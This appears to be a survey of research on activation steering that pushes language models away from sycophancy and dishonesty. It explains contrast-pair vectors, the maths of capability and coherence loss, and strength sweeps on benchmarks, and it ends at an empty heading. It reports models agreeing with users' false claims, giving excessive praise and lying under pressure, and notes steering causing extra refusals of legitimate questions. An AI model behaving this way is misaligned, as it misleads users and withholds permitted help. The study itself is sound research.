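# Capability and coherence costs of steering language models away from sycophancy and dishonesty

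## Sycophancy, dishonesty and how steering works

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour as it runs, without retraining it. The model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and steering adds another list, the steering vector, to these activations partway through the computation. Researchers have used steering to make models more honest and less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). But it can also garble a model's prose, lower its scores on unrelated tests, and unintentionally change other behaviours.

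### Forms of sycophancy

Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) defines sycophancy as favouring responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, a definition that is still common. The study found this behaviour in all five leading assistants it covered, on four free-form writing tasks. *PARROT* (2025) lists the tasks as biased feedback, revising an answer under challenge, conforming to the user's view on open questions, and repeating the user's mistakes. These behaviours are fairly different, so a definition that covers them all has to be broad. In this broad sense, sycophancy is agreeing with, yielding to or praising a user because of what the user wants rather than what is true.

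Agreement is the most studied form of sycophancy. Nina Panickssery (2023), in *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, distinguished two kinds. In opinion sycophancy, the model sides with the user on a question with no correct answer, such as a political one. In dishonest sycophancy, it tells a self-described flat-earther that the earth is flat even though it internally represents the earth as round. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used an arithmetic version, in which a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that answers 6 when asked neutrally answers 5 instead. They kept only questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt, so that they would not count ignorance as sycophancy. If the user had claimed 6, the same "I agree" would have been genuine agreement, which a good intervention should preserve.

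A model can also reverse a correct or well-reasoned position because the user pushed back, without new information, arguments or context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls this stance instability under pressure. The category excludes reversals prompted by new arguments, since a model should change its answer in response to a good one.

Flattery is separate from agreement, since a model can disagree with a user and still flatter them. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score it as the praise a response contains minus the praise the situation warrants. "Great job" is warranted when a five-year-old does a sum, but not when an engineer does. By that measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excessive praise. The rate varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 1.3%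 on economics questions.

Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy requires a false statement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that it does not, and defines sycophancy as affirming the user in place of independent judgement. Warmth or empathy alone does not meet this definition. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts with signals from the user, and social sycophancy, such as validation and excessive praise, which can be more or less bad depending on context. A drop in measured sycophancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form was tested.

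### Dishonesty is not the same as error

A model is dishonest when it states or implies something that it represents as false. A model that repeats a falsehood may instead lack better information. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact. Several neutral prompts ask about the same fact without pressure, and if the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second model extracts the position taken in each response. Honesty compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy compares the belief with the truth, so a model that consistently answers 4%, with or without pressure, is honest but inaccurate.

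Across 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60, respectively). Ren and colleagues therefore object to developers presenting scores on truthfulness tests as evidence of honesty.

"Belief" here means only an answer the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. MASK does not count evasive answers or omissions as lies, and its dataset avoids matters of opinion, so it excludes most flattery and most opinion sycophancy. The overlap between sycophancy and dishonesty is roughly Panickssery's second category, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it gives the correct answer without pressure.

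### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four small open models. One of them, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each activation.

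In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes the result. Both steps add their output to the existing list instead of replacing it, and engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Anything added at layer 13 therefore stays in the sum that every later layer receives.

A list of 4,096 numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Steering relies on the finding that some traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. The correspondence varies between layers. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the early layers of Qwen3-30B mostly encoded agreement of any kind, while by layers 20 to 30 a single direction separated sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly.

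### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

The usual recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions and wrote each one out twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once in the letter of the candid one. Two such texts form a contrast pair. They ran both through the model, recorded the activation at the answer letter, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Since the question is identical within a pair, most of what it contributes cancels out. In symbols,

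v = mean(wanted) − mean(unwanted)

where each mean is over activations at one chosen layer. To steer, one replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a number the researcher picks. Many papers build the vector the other way round, as sycophantic minus candid, and then subtract it. The arithmetic is the same with the sign of α reversed.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and we had two contrast pairs. The candid answers give (1, 5) and (3, 7), with mean (2, 6). The sycophantic answers give (5, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (5, 2). Then v = (2, 6) − (5, 2) = (−3, 4), which has length 5. A new question then produces the activation h = (8, 6).

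| α | h′ = h + αv | Position along the direction of v |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (11, 2) | −5 |
| 0 | (8, 6) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (6.5, 8) | 2.5 |
| 1 | (5, 10) | 5 |
| 2 | (2, 14) | 10 |

The last column shows how far the activation lies towards the candid side. The sycophantic examples average −1.4 and the candid ones 3.6. A strength of 0.5 moves the activation most of the way to the candid average, 1 moves it past that average, and 2 moves it far beyond any of the examples. This may partly explain why stronger steering does more harm to capability and coherence.

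Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. This is uniform steering, whereas selective methods intervene only where the activations meet a set condition.

### The 2023 posts and the first dispute

Sycophancy steering began a few months before that paper, with two posts by Panickssery in the summer of 2023. The first post steered Llama 2 7B, before any chat training, with a vector averaged from 5,000 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to opinion questions. Subtracting the vector raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and adding it lowered the score. With the vector added, the model said that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill a person, but with the vector subtracted, it said the person would be fine. Panickssery took these results as a sign that opinion sycophancy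 and untruthfulness share a cause. Commenters wanted comparisons with a random vector and with a plain instruction not to be sycophantic. One suggested that the vector might merely reduce the influence of earlier parts of the conversation, which Panickssery thought unlikely.

The second post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (9 August 2023), used the chat version, which Meta had trained on human ratings. Adding the vector made the model call dessert for every meal "a great idea". The model politely disagreed both when the vector was subtracted and when no steering was applied.

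Alex Turner, a researcher who had worked on earlier steering vectors, commented that steering seemed to reduce sycophancy beyond what Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, doubted that this was much evidence about fine-tuning. He replied that Meta had probably not bothered to train against obvious sycophancy, and that if it had, the sycophancy would have gone away. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that steering amounted to a single large step of ordinary training towards the good examples and away from the bad.

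Turner later reported a direct comparison of fine-tuning and steering. The team fine-tuned one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice pairs that had produced the steering vector, then had Claude 2 judge free-form answers to other questions. The unmodified model was sycophantic in 8% of answers. Fine-tuning against sycophancy reduced this to 2%, subtracting the vector to 1%, and doing both to 2%. The methods differed more when used to increase sycophancy. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 12.5%, adding the vector to 22%, and doing both to 32.5%.

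Turner argued that fine-tuning and steering extract different things from the same data. Once fine-tuning has made the model certain to pick the right letter, it can learn nothing more from the examples. The activations behind the two letters can still differ, and a steering vector captures that difference. But the striking results are all for making a model more sycophantic, while a mitigation is meant to make it less so. A reader pointed out that Greenblatt's comment was about reducing sycophancy, where fine-tuning had worked and adding steering had no measurable effect. Turner agreed that Greenblatt had spoken only of reduction, but replied that both rates were near zero, so the test left no room for the benefits to add up. That seems right, so the experiment did not settle the original disagreement.

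### Why strengths from different papers do not compare

In the August post, Panickssery steered Llama 2 7B Chat with multipliers of 40 and 50, while the December paper used multipliers of 1 and 2 for the same model. The multiplier α alone doesn't determine how strongly a model is steered, so the smaller values don't show that the later steering needed less force.

Part of the reason is the length of the vector, which is 5 in the worked example. If we first shrink the vector to length 1, as *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does with its sycophancy vector, α must be 5 to produce the change that α = 1 produced before.

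The size of the activations matters as much. Adding a vector of length 5 disturbs an activation of length 10 far more than one of length 100. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and needed strengths of 5 to 25 for Llama-3.1-8B but 100 to 250 for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose activations are generally larger. Activations also grow with depth, so the best α rose from layer to layer within each model. Papers still conventionally report strength in raw units, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out.

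Researchers also differ in how often they add the vector. Some steer one layer and others steer all of them, and because the residual stream is a sum, repeated additions accumulate. The choice of token positions alone can determine the result. When Klerings and colleagues tried to turn "It is snowing" into the past tense, steering just before the verb produced "It was snowing". Steering at the verb itself changed nothing, and applying the same vector throughout generation produced a sentence beginning "It was a day".

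A partial remedy is to report strength relative to the activations. Raj defines

η = |α| × (length of v) ÷ (average length of activations at that layer)

In the worked example, if 10 is a typical length, α = 1 gives η = 0.5. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) redefines α as a fraction of the current activation's length, so α = 1 means something different there. Relative strength corrects for differences in scale, but the effect of steering still depends on the depth at which it is applied. Raj applied η = 0.20 at seven depths and measured how much steering one behaviour changed another. The average effect was about 0.036 at the most sensitive depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the others. It is safer to compare methods by what they achieve for a given loss of capability or coherence than by any measure of strength.

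### Four costs and how researchers measure them

Choosing a steering strength is still largely trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that too little steering leaves behaviour unchanged, while too much degrades performance.

Lost coherence is damage to fluency, structure or grammar. It can appear at steering strengths where the answer still makes sense. In the August post, for example, a steered answer about crystals included the phrase "spiritual well-alone". Lost capability is a fall in scores on general tests. In Turner's post, a vector for willingness to accept correction lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by about 6 percentage points, while other vectors barely changed it.

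Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the target behaviour and nothing else. Panickssery found that subtracting the sycophancy vector sometimes produced factual errors because it made the model more disagreeable in general. The post's example is weak evidence for this, since both the steered and unsteered models denied that all positive numbers are positive. An off-target effect is any particular unintended change, such as the extra refusals of legitimate questions that Turner's team saw when they steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from making things up.

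Studies of how steering affects capability and coherence repeatedly use three benchmarks. MMLU measures knowledge and problem-solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. MT-Bench tests conversation and instruction-following with 80 two-part questions, and a strong model grades the replies from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval uses about 800 instructions and measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's replies to a reference model's.

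An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's text against written instructions. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval both rely on LLM judges, which make large studies affordable but are imperfect. In the August post, Claude 2 gave lower truthfulness scores on average than GPT-4, though both showed the same trend. MASK's automated verdicts on lying matched human labels in 86.4% of a validation sample. Excessive praise seems harder to judge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.700 against human annotations when asked directly, while the context-aware measure of Vennemeyer and colleagues reached 0.919.

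### Mitigation or analysis tool

Developers who want a less sycophantic or more honest model have to decide whether to steer it in everyday use, given the losses in capability and coherence and the alternatives of prompting and fine-tuning. One answer is yes, at least alongside other methods. Turner stressed that adding a fixed vector only changes a constant the model already adds at that layer, so it requires no extra computation at run time. He expected the method to work on frontier models and hoped to see it in standard alignment pipelines.

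The other answer is that steering is mainly a way to study models. If adding a direction reliably changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction plays a causal part in it, even if the steered model is unfit for customers. Klerings and colleagues reached a similar view from their work on verbs. They could set the tense of a freely chosen sentence more than nine times in ten, but the content often changed too. For example, a sentence about a sunset over the ocean became one about a 25-year-old vegetarian. They concluded that steering works for causal verification but is not yet a perfect method of control.

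## Why damage grows with steering strength

In theory, when the steering strength α is small, the change in the target behaviour is roughly proportional to α, while the disturbance to the model's output as a whole is roughly proportional to α². Halving α then halves the benefit but removes three-quarters of the disturbance. This follows from basic calculus, but it holds only near α = 0, and disturbance is not quite the same as damage.

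### Linear gain, quadratic disturbance

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let B(α) be the rate of the target behaviour at strength α, such as the probability of a candid answer. If B changes smoothly, then for small α

B(α) ≈ B(0) + sα

where s is the slope at zero. Researchers choose the steering vector v so that s is not zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the divergence between the steered and unsteered outputs has its minimum at α = 0. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so there is no term in α, and the leading term is in α²:

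KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

The Fisher information F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changing the activation in each direction, and vᵀFv is the sensitivity it gives for v. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for vectors added at an intermediate layer, using the chain rule to compute F at that layer from F at the output.

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and then converts the logits to probabilities. Steering just before the output adds something to each logit. According to *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), vᵀFv is then the variance of those additions under the original probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

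Suppose steering at strength α raises the share of a model's answers that are candid by 20α percentage points and lowers its score on a general test by 2α² points. At α = 1, candour rises by 20 points and the score falls by 2. At α = 3, candour rises by 60 points and the score falls by 18, so the gain in candour per point lost drops from 10 to 3.3. At α = 6, candour would rise by 120 points, which is impossible, so the approximation must fail before then.

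A model that chooses between two tokens illustrates the failure. In this example, the unsteered model answers "yes" with probability 80% and "no" with 20%, and steering adds α to the logit of "no".

| α | Probability of "no" | Linear estimate | KL divergence | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 36% | 0.095 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 83.4% | 68% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
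| 10 | almost 100% | 180% | 6.4 | 8.0 |

The estimates are excellent at 0.1, rough at 1 and poor at 3. As α grows, the quadratic formula first underestimates the divergence and then overestimates it. The probability follows an S-shaped curve because steering adds a fixed amount per unit of α to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same rule for concepts in general, assuming they correspond to nearly perpendicular directions.

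In a real model, later layers also bend the response. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) gives an upper limit on the divergence that allows for this:

KL ≤ ¼a²α² + ¼aLα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

Here a is the size of the change in the logits per unit of strength, and L limits how sharply the response curves. When α reaches 2a/L, the limit is four times its α² term. The range in which the quadratic formula is guaranteed can be tiny. In a synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than that range. The formula still gave almost exactly the right steering direction, even though its estimate of the damage had no guarantee.

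The divergence includes the change we wanted, which in the yes/no example is all of it, so it should not be read as damage. It also grows quadratically because its minimum is at α = 0, but a model's MMLU score need not have its maximum there, so steering could raise or lower that score in proportion to α. To predict a quadratic loss on tests, we need a further assumption about how steering affects unrelated questions.

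### Alignment against helpfulness

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) make such an assumption in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They assume that on unrelated questions, a steering vector randomly raises or lowers the logits of right and wrong answers. When the changes are small, their effects largely cancel out, leaving a loss proportional to α². They define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer, and alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one, so alignment runs from −1 to 1.

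For alignment, they assume that the steering changes the final activation in a direction that cleanly separates aligned from misaligned answers. They then prove that alignment is at least

tanh(kα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is alignment without steering and k depends on the model and the vector. This is another S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. By this formula, a model that already behaves well has less to gain from each unit of strength. In Turner's comparison, for instance, the unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat was sycophantic in 8% of answers, which makes B₀ equal to 0.84. The slope there is less than a third of its value for a model that is sycophantic half the time, and nothing in the theory makes the damage smaller to match.

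Wolf and colleagues' abstract describes a linear gain in alignment and a quadratic loss of helpfulness as steering strength α increases, but their theorem proves something somewhat weaker about helpfulness. It gives only an upper limit, which falls with α² near zero and tends to zero at large α. This guarantees that strong steering does harm, but helpfulness could be well below the limit even when steering is weak. The evidence that weak steering does little harm therefore comes from their experiments.

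They steered the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat version towards them. They then used the same vectors while testing the models on coding problems and on MMLU questions about international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. Alignment followed the predicted S-shape. Helpfulness peaked near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of alignment for every behaviour, with a loss of helpfulness they considered tolerable.

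The size of the gain was harder to predict than its shape. Estimates of k from the activations ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, but matching the measured alignment curves required values from 0.5 to 3. The experiments also did not test sycophancy or honesty.

Greenblatt suggests that steering might amount to one large step of training. Wolf and colleagues show that each step of preference training is equivalent to steering with a strength equal to the learning rate. But fine-tuning takes many small steps on several behaviours, while steering takes one large step on a single behaviour. They think this helps fine-tuning preserve helpfulness better, though steering has the advantage that its strength can be adjusted at run time.

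### Equal lengths, unequal costs

Two vectors of the same length can differ enormously in vᵀFv. Wang and colleagues measured the effective number of directions that carry most of a model's sensitivity. In GPT-2 Small, which uses 768 numbers per activation, it rose from about 18 at layer 3 to about 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, using an approximation that kept only the 50 leading directions. A push along most other directions barely changes the next token, even at a length that would change it a great deal along one of these.

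Some of the damage from steering is avoidable. Wang and colleagues calculated the vector that achieves a given change in the target with the least total divergence, and tested it on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". They compared methods only where both reached the same target. Panickssery and colleagues' contrast-pair method disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens a median of 1.4 times as much as the calculated vector on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much on Qwen3-8B, though it did better in about three cases in ten. In the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, correcting for sensitivity made no significant difference.

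Verb endings are unusually easy to target because a short list of word pairs defines them completely. Nobody can write such a list for honesty, so the wanted change is harder to separate from the unwanted one.

### Normalisation turns addition into rotation

A transformer normalises the activation before each attention step and each feed-forward network, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard length. The later computation therefore depends mainly on the activation's direction. Adding a steering vector changes that direction by an amount that depends on the vector's length relative to the activation's.

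Adding a vector at right angles to an activation of length 100 turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is the added length divided by 100. Rescaling the result to length 1 shows how much of it points along each of the two original directions.

| Length added | Turn | Part along the steering vector | Part along the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11° | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 27° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
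| 100 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 79° | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Adding the steering vector here leaves the original part of the activation unchanged, but rescaling then shrinks it. When the added length grows fivefold, from 20 to 100, the part along the steering vector grows about 3.6 times, while the loss from the original part grows about fifteenfold, from 2% to 29%. This matches the calculus, where the gain starts out linear and the loss starts out quadratic. Real steering vectors are rarely at exact right angles to the activation, and real normalisation also reweights individual coordinates, so the angles are only a guide.

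As the steering vector gets longer, the angle by which it turns the activation approaches 90°, and the original activation contributes almost nothing to the result. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* similarly proves that when the same vector is added at every token of a full transformer and α increases without limit, the logits come to depend only on the steering vector. The model then predicts the same next token whatever the user asked.

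Normalisation corrects an activation's unusual length but not its unusual direction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models each layer as having a manifold, or curved surface, of activations that it handles stably. Entesari and colleagues warn that unconstrained steering can push activations away from those that occur naturally. A layer may process such an activation badly even if steering only modestly changes its direction.

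### Most tokens rise and then fall

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* also derives how steering changes each token's probability in a simplified model without normalisation. It assumes that the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, that every training context belongs to one concept, and that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Under these assumptions, steering with a difference of means with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the results to sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average after contexts that do not.

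As α grows, a token gains probability while its M is above the current average. Tokens with high M take up more of the probability and raise that average, so one token after another drops below it. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then decline, until only those with the highest M remain. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, which leaves a range of strengths where steering favours relevant words without collapsing onto a few of them.

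As the steering strength α increases, the probability of the target concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve. When α is small, cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, increases by about ½α² times the average variance of M. The paper concludes that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows in the simple model because it is perfectly trained, so any change to its predictions makes them worse. A real model makes errors that steering can correct, so steering can improve its score on a particular test, as it did on TruthfulQA in Panickssery's first post.

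Tests of these predictions covered eleven models, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and twelve concepts, including lying and sycophancy. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at high strengths, as the normalisation argument implies. The probabilities of most tokens also rose and then fell as α increased.

The results for whole concepts were messier, with less regular curves for lying than for joy and erratic effects from steering early layers. An LLM judge decided whether each text expressed the concept, and it had instructions to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence. A rising curve therefore does not show that the model produced usable text. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under the sycophancy vector included "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable". Under the lying vector they included "thieves"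 and "truth", which relate to the topic of lying but are not themselves lies.

The paper recommends choosing the steering strength α in two steps. The first is to find the highest α before the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. The second is to search below that value for the α that produces the most target behaviour while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit. The target behaviour peaks at different strengths for different prompts, so a fixed α will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

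### One vector, four tasks

Changing a steering vector's strength can change which behavior it produces, as Hewitt (2026) shows in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In the results so far, more strength produced more of the same trait until quality declined. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, under which concepts correspond to directions in activation space and intensity is the distance along the direction. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, but for only one task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third one.

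This is consistent with the calculus, since any smooth response looks linear close enough to zero, but it makes extrapolating from low steering strengths unreliable. A developer who tests a vector at α = 1 and finds more candour and no side effects cannot assume that α = 3 will increase candour further, or that it will only amplify side effects too small to detect at α = 1, because the stronger setting might have entirely different effects.

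One objection is that Hewitt went looking for such vectors, and that vectors averaged from contrast pairs may seldom behave this way. He replies that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and preserve quality better than averaged ones, and that an average of activations has no special claim to be natural. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. He also concedes that additive steering works well, and that his constructions do not rule out some directions being truly linear. His experiments do not show how often steering strength fails to work as a dial for ordinary sycophancy vectors, but they do show that it can fail, which is reason enough to test a vector at the strength at which it will be used.

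### Predicting which vectors are unreliable

A steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another at the same strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) takes this as evidence against a single global direction for each concept. It instead proposes an axis surrounded by sectors that are sensitive or insensitive to steering.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training data that steering would be unreliable. He applied the contrast-pair method to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the differences within individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions.

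The average does not show how much the individual differences vary in direction. In the previous section's worked example, the two differences were (−4, 4) and (−2, 4), which both point close to their mean of (−3, 4). Differences of (−10, 4) and (4, 4) have the same mean and so give the same steering vector, but (4, 4) is nearly at right angles to it.

Steering was also more reliable where the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Rewording the training prompts helped less. Braun compared seven prompt formats and found that their vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. He concludes that steering is unreliable because a single straight direction sometimes approximates the model's representation of a behaviour poorly.

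An unreliable vector also does more damage for the same gain in candour. Suppose a poor vector yields 10α points of candour instead of 20α, with the same damage of 2α² points. To gain 20 points of candour, a developer must use α = 2 instead of α = 1, and loses 8 points instead of 2. Halving a vector's effectiveness therefore quadruples the damage for the same gain. Checking how well the contrast pairs agree takes little extra work, since the recipe already computes their differences.

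### How wide the useful range is, and what fails first

The theory explains why a useful range of strengths should exist, but not how wide it is in a given model. The width depends on s, vᵀFv and the higher-order terms, all of which vary with the layer and the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' direct estimates of k were well below the values that fitted their alignment curves, so even careful measurements of activations may not locate the range.

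The damage also depends on the length of the answer. Entesari and colleagues note that the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If every token adds the same amount, a 500-token answer accumulates 100 times as much divergence as a 5-token one. Each steered token also becomes input for the tokens that follow, so an early change can alter the rest of the answer. A steering strength that does no harm on a multiple-choice test, where the model outputs a single letter, may therefore damage an essay.

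The formulas also can't show which abilities will fail first. KL divergence depends on how much probability moves, not on what the tokens mean. Moving 5% of the probability from "big" to "large" produces the same KL divergence as moving it from the right digit of a sum to a wrong one, if the starting probabilities are the same. Wolf and colleagues' assumption of random pushes has a similar limitation because it treats all unrelated tasks alike. A developer who wants to know whether arithmetic, code or grammar will fail first has to test each one.

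## Strength sweeps on fixed-answer tests

To find out how far they can steer a model, researchers usually run a sweep, in which they vary the steering strength α and record how often the model picks the sycophantic answer to questions with a fixed set of answers. Careful researchers also run a general test such as MMLU at each strength, so that they can compare the drop in sycophancy with any loss of general ability. In most sweeps, steering reduces sycophantic choices, by between a few and 71 percentage points. But several sweeps, including the one with the largest reductions, don't include a general test, and some of the reductions are what we would expect if the model had started guessing.

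### How a sweep works

In one typical question, a user who describes himself as a devout Sikh asks whether the model agrees more that (A) living by Sikh teachings is essential for spiritual fulfilment or (B) those teachings are one path among several. The researcher measures the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, then averages the probability of the sycophantic letter over all the questions.

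Scoring a fixed-answer test takes one token per question, and nobody has to interpret the answer. Free text is harder to mark. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) compares two ways of marking replies from two small models that were challenged on trivia questions. If the correct answer is Mars, a text search counts "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct because it contains "Mars". When a language model instead judged which answer each reply settled on, the measured rate of capitulation rose by about 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other.

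On multiple-choice tests, models can favour one letter whatever answer it stands for. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A on questions about philosophical opinions. They therefore asked each of their 300 questions twice, swapping the options the second time.

Sweeps also get large quickly. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested 22 layers at five strengths each, which took 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. They then ranked the layers by how well the contrast pairs separate along the steering vector. Testing only the top three layers took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97% of the best achievable gain. The ranking is based only on the target behaviour, however, so the layers it picks may not be the ones where steering does the least damage.

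### A small effect with a lopsided cost

Panickssery and colleagues ran an early sweep of this kind on Llama 2 Chat. They tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, and scored each behaviour on 50 questions not used to build the vector. The table gives the average probability of the sycophantic answer and, for MMLU, of the correct answer.

| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
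|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, 7B model | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy, 13B model | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| MMLU, 13B model | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy in both models, but so did adding it, which should have increased sycophancy. On the 13B model, each of the other six behaviours tested rose when its vector was added and fell when it was subtracted. The drop in sycophancy therefore seems to come partly from disturbing the model, in addition to any effect specific to the vector's direction.

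The MMLU test used ten questions from each of the 57 subjects, with the options cut to two. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the score by 5 percentage points. Guessing scores 0.50 on this version, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 13 points to 8. Subtracting the vector for hallucination (making things up) lowered the score by 6 points. These were the two largest losses in the study, and they came from the two vectors a developer would most want to subtract to make a model more candid.

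Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering does not significantly affect MMLU. That is a fair summary of all seven vectors together, since on average adding them did not lower the score and subtracting them lowered it by about 3 points. It is less fair for subtracting the sycophancy vector, the use that matters here, which lowered the 13B model's MMLU score by more than the 2 points it gained on TruthfulQA.

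This sweep also used only mild strengths, because larger multipliers had made open-ended text worse in earlier trials, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. Losses can be much larger at the strengths that other methods use. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by about 3, 13 or 16 points, depending on the steering rule.

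### Setting a budget for losses

Raj ran a stricter sweep, which set the acceptable loss of capability in advance. It covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering had the largest effect and tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. He kept the most effective strength that lowered scores by no more than a set limit (1, 3 or 5 percentage points) on each of three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene). He then tested that layer and strength, unchanged, on new questions.

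The behavioural effects held up very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the original and new questions, but the limits on losses held up less well. An operating point survived only if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the loss limit on all three tests. With a limit of 1 point, 37.5% of the operating points survived, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. So a setting that looks harmless when a developer measures it once, on the same questions used to choose it, may well do more harm than it appears to.

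Some of the failures at the 1-point budget may be due to sampling error, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget. If steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, and helps as often as it hurts, the true loss is zero, but the lower end of the interval will typically be about 1.1 points below zero. Proving a loss of less than 1 point takes more questions than most studies use.

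Raj also compared the learned vectors with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built from shuffled labels. The learned vectors had much larger effects, which is good evidence that direction matters. But the budget limits losses only on the tests it includes. Some operating points that met it still did worse on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) or WikiText-2 (predicting encyclopedia text), which Raj had kept out of the selection. He also chose the layer before looking at capability, so he could not pick one with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage.

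### Steering attention heads

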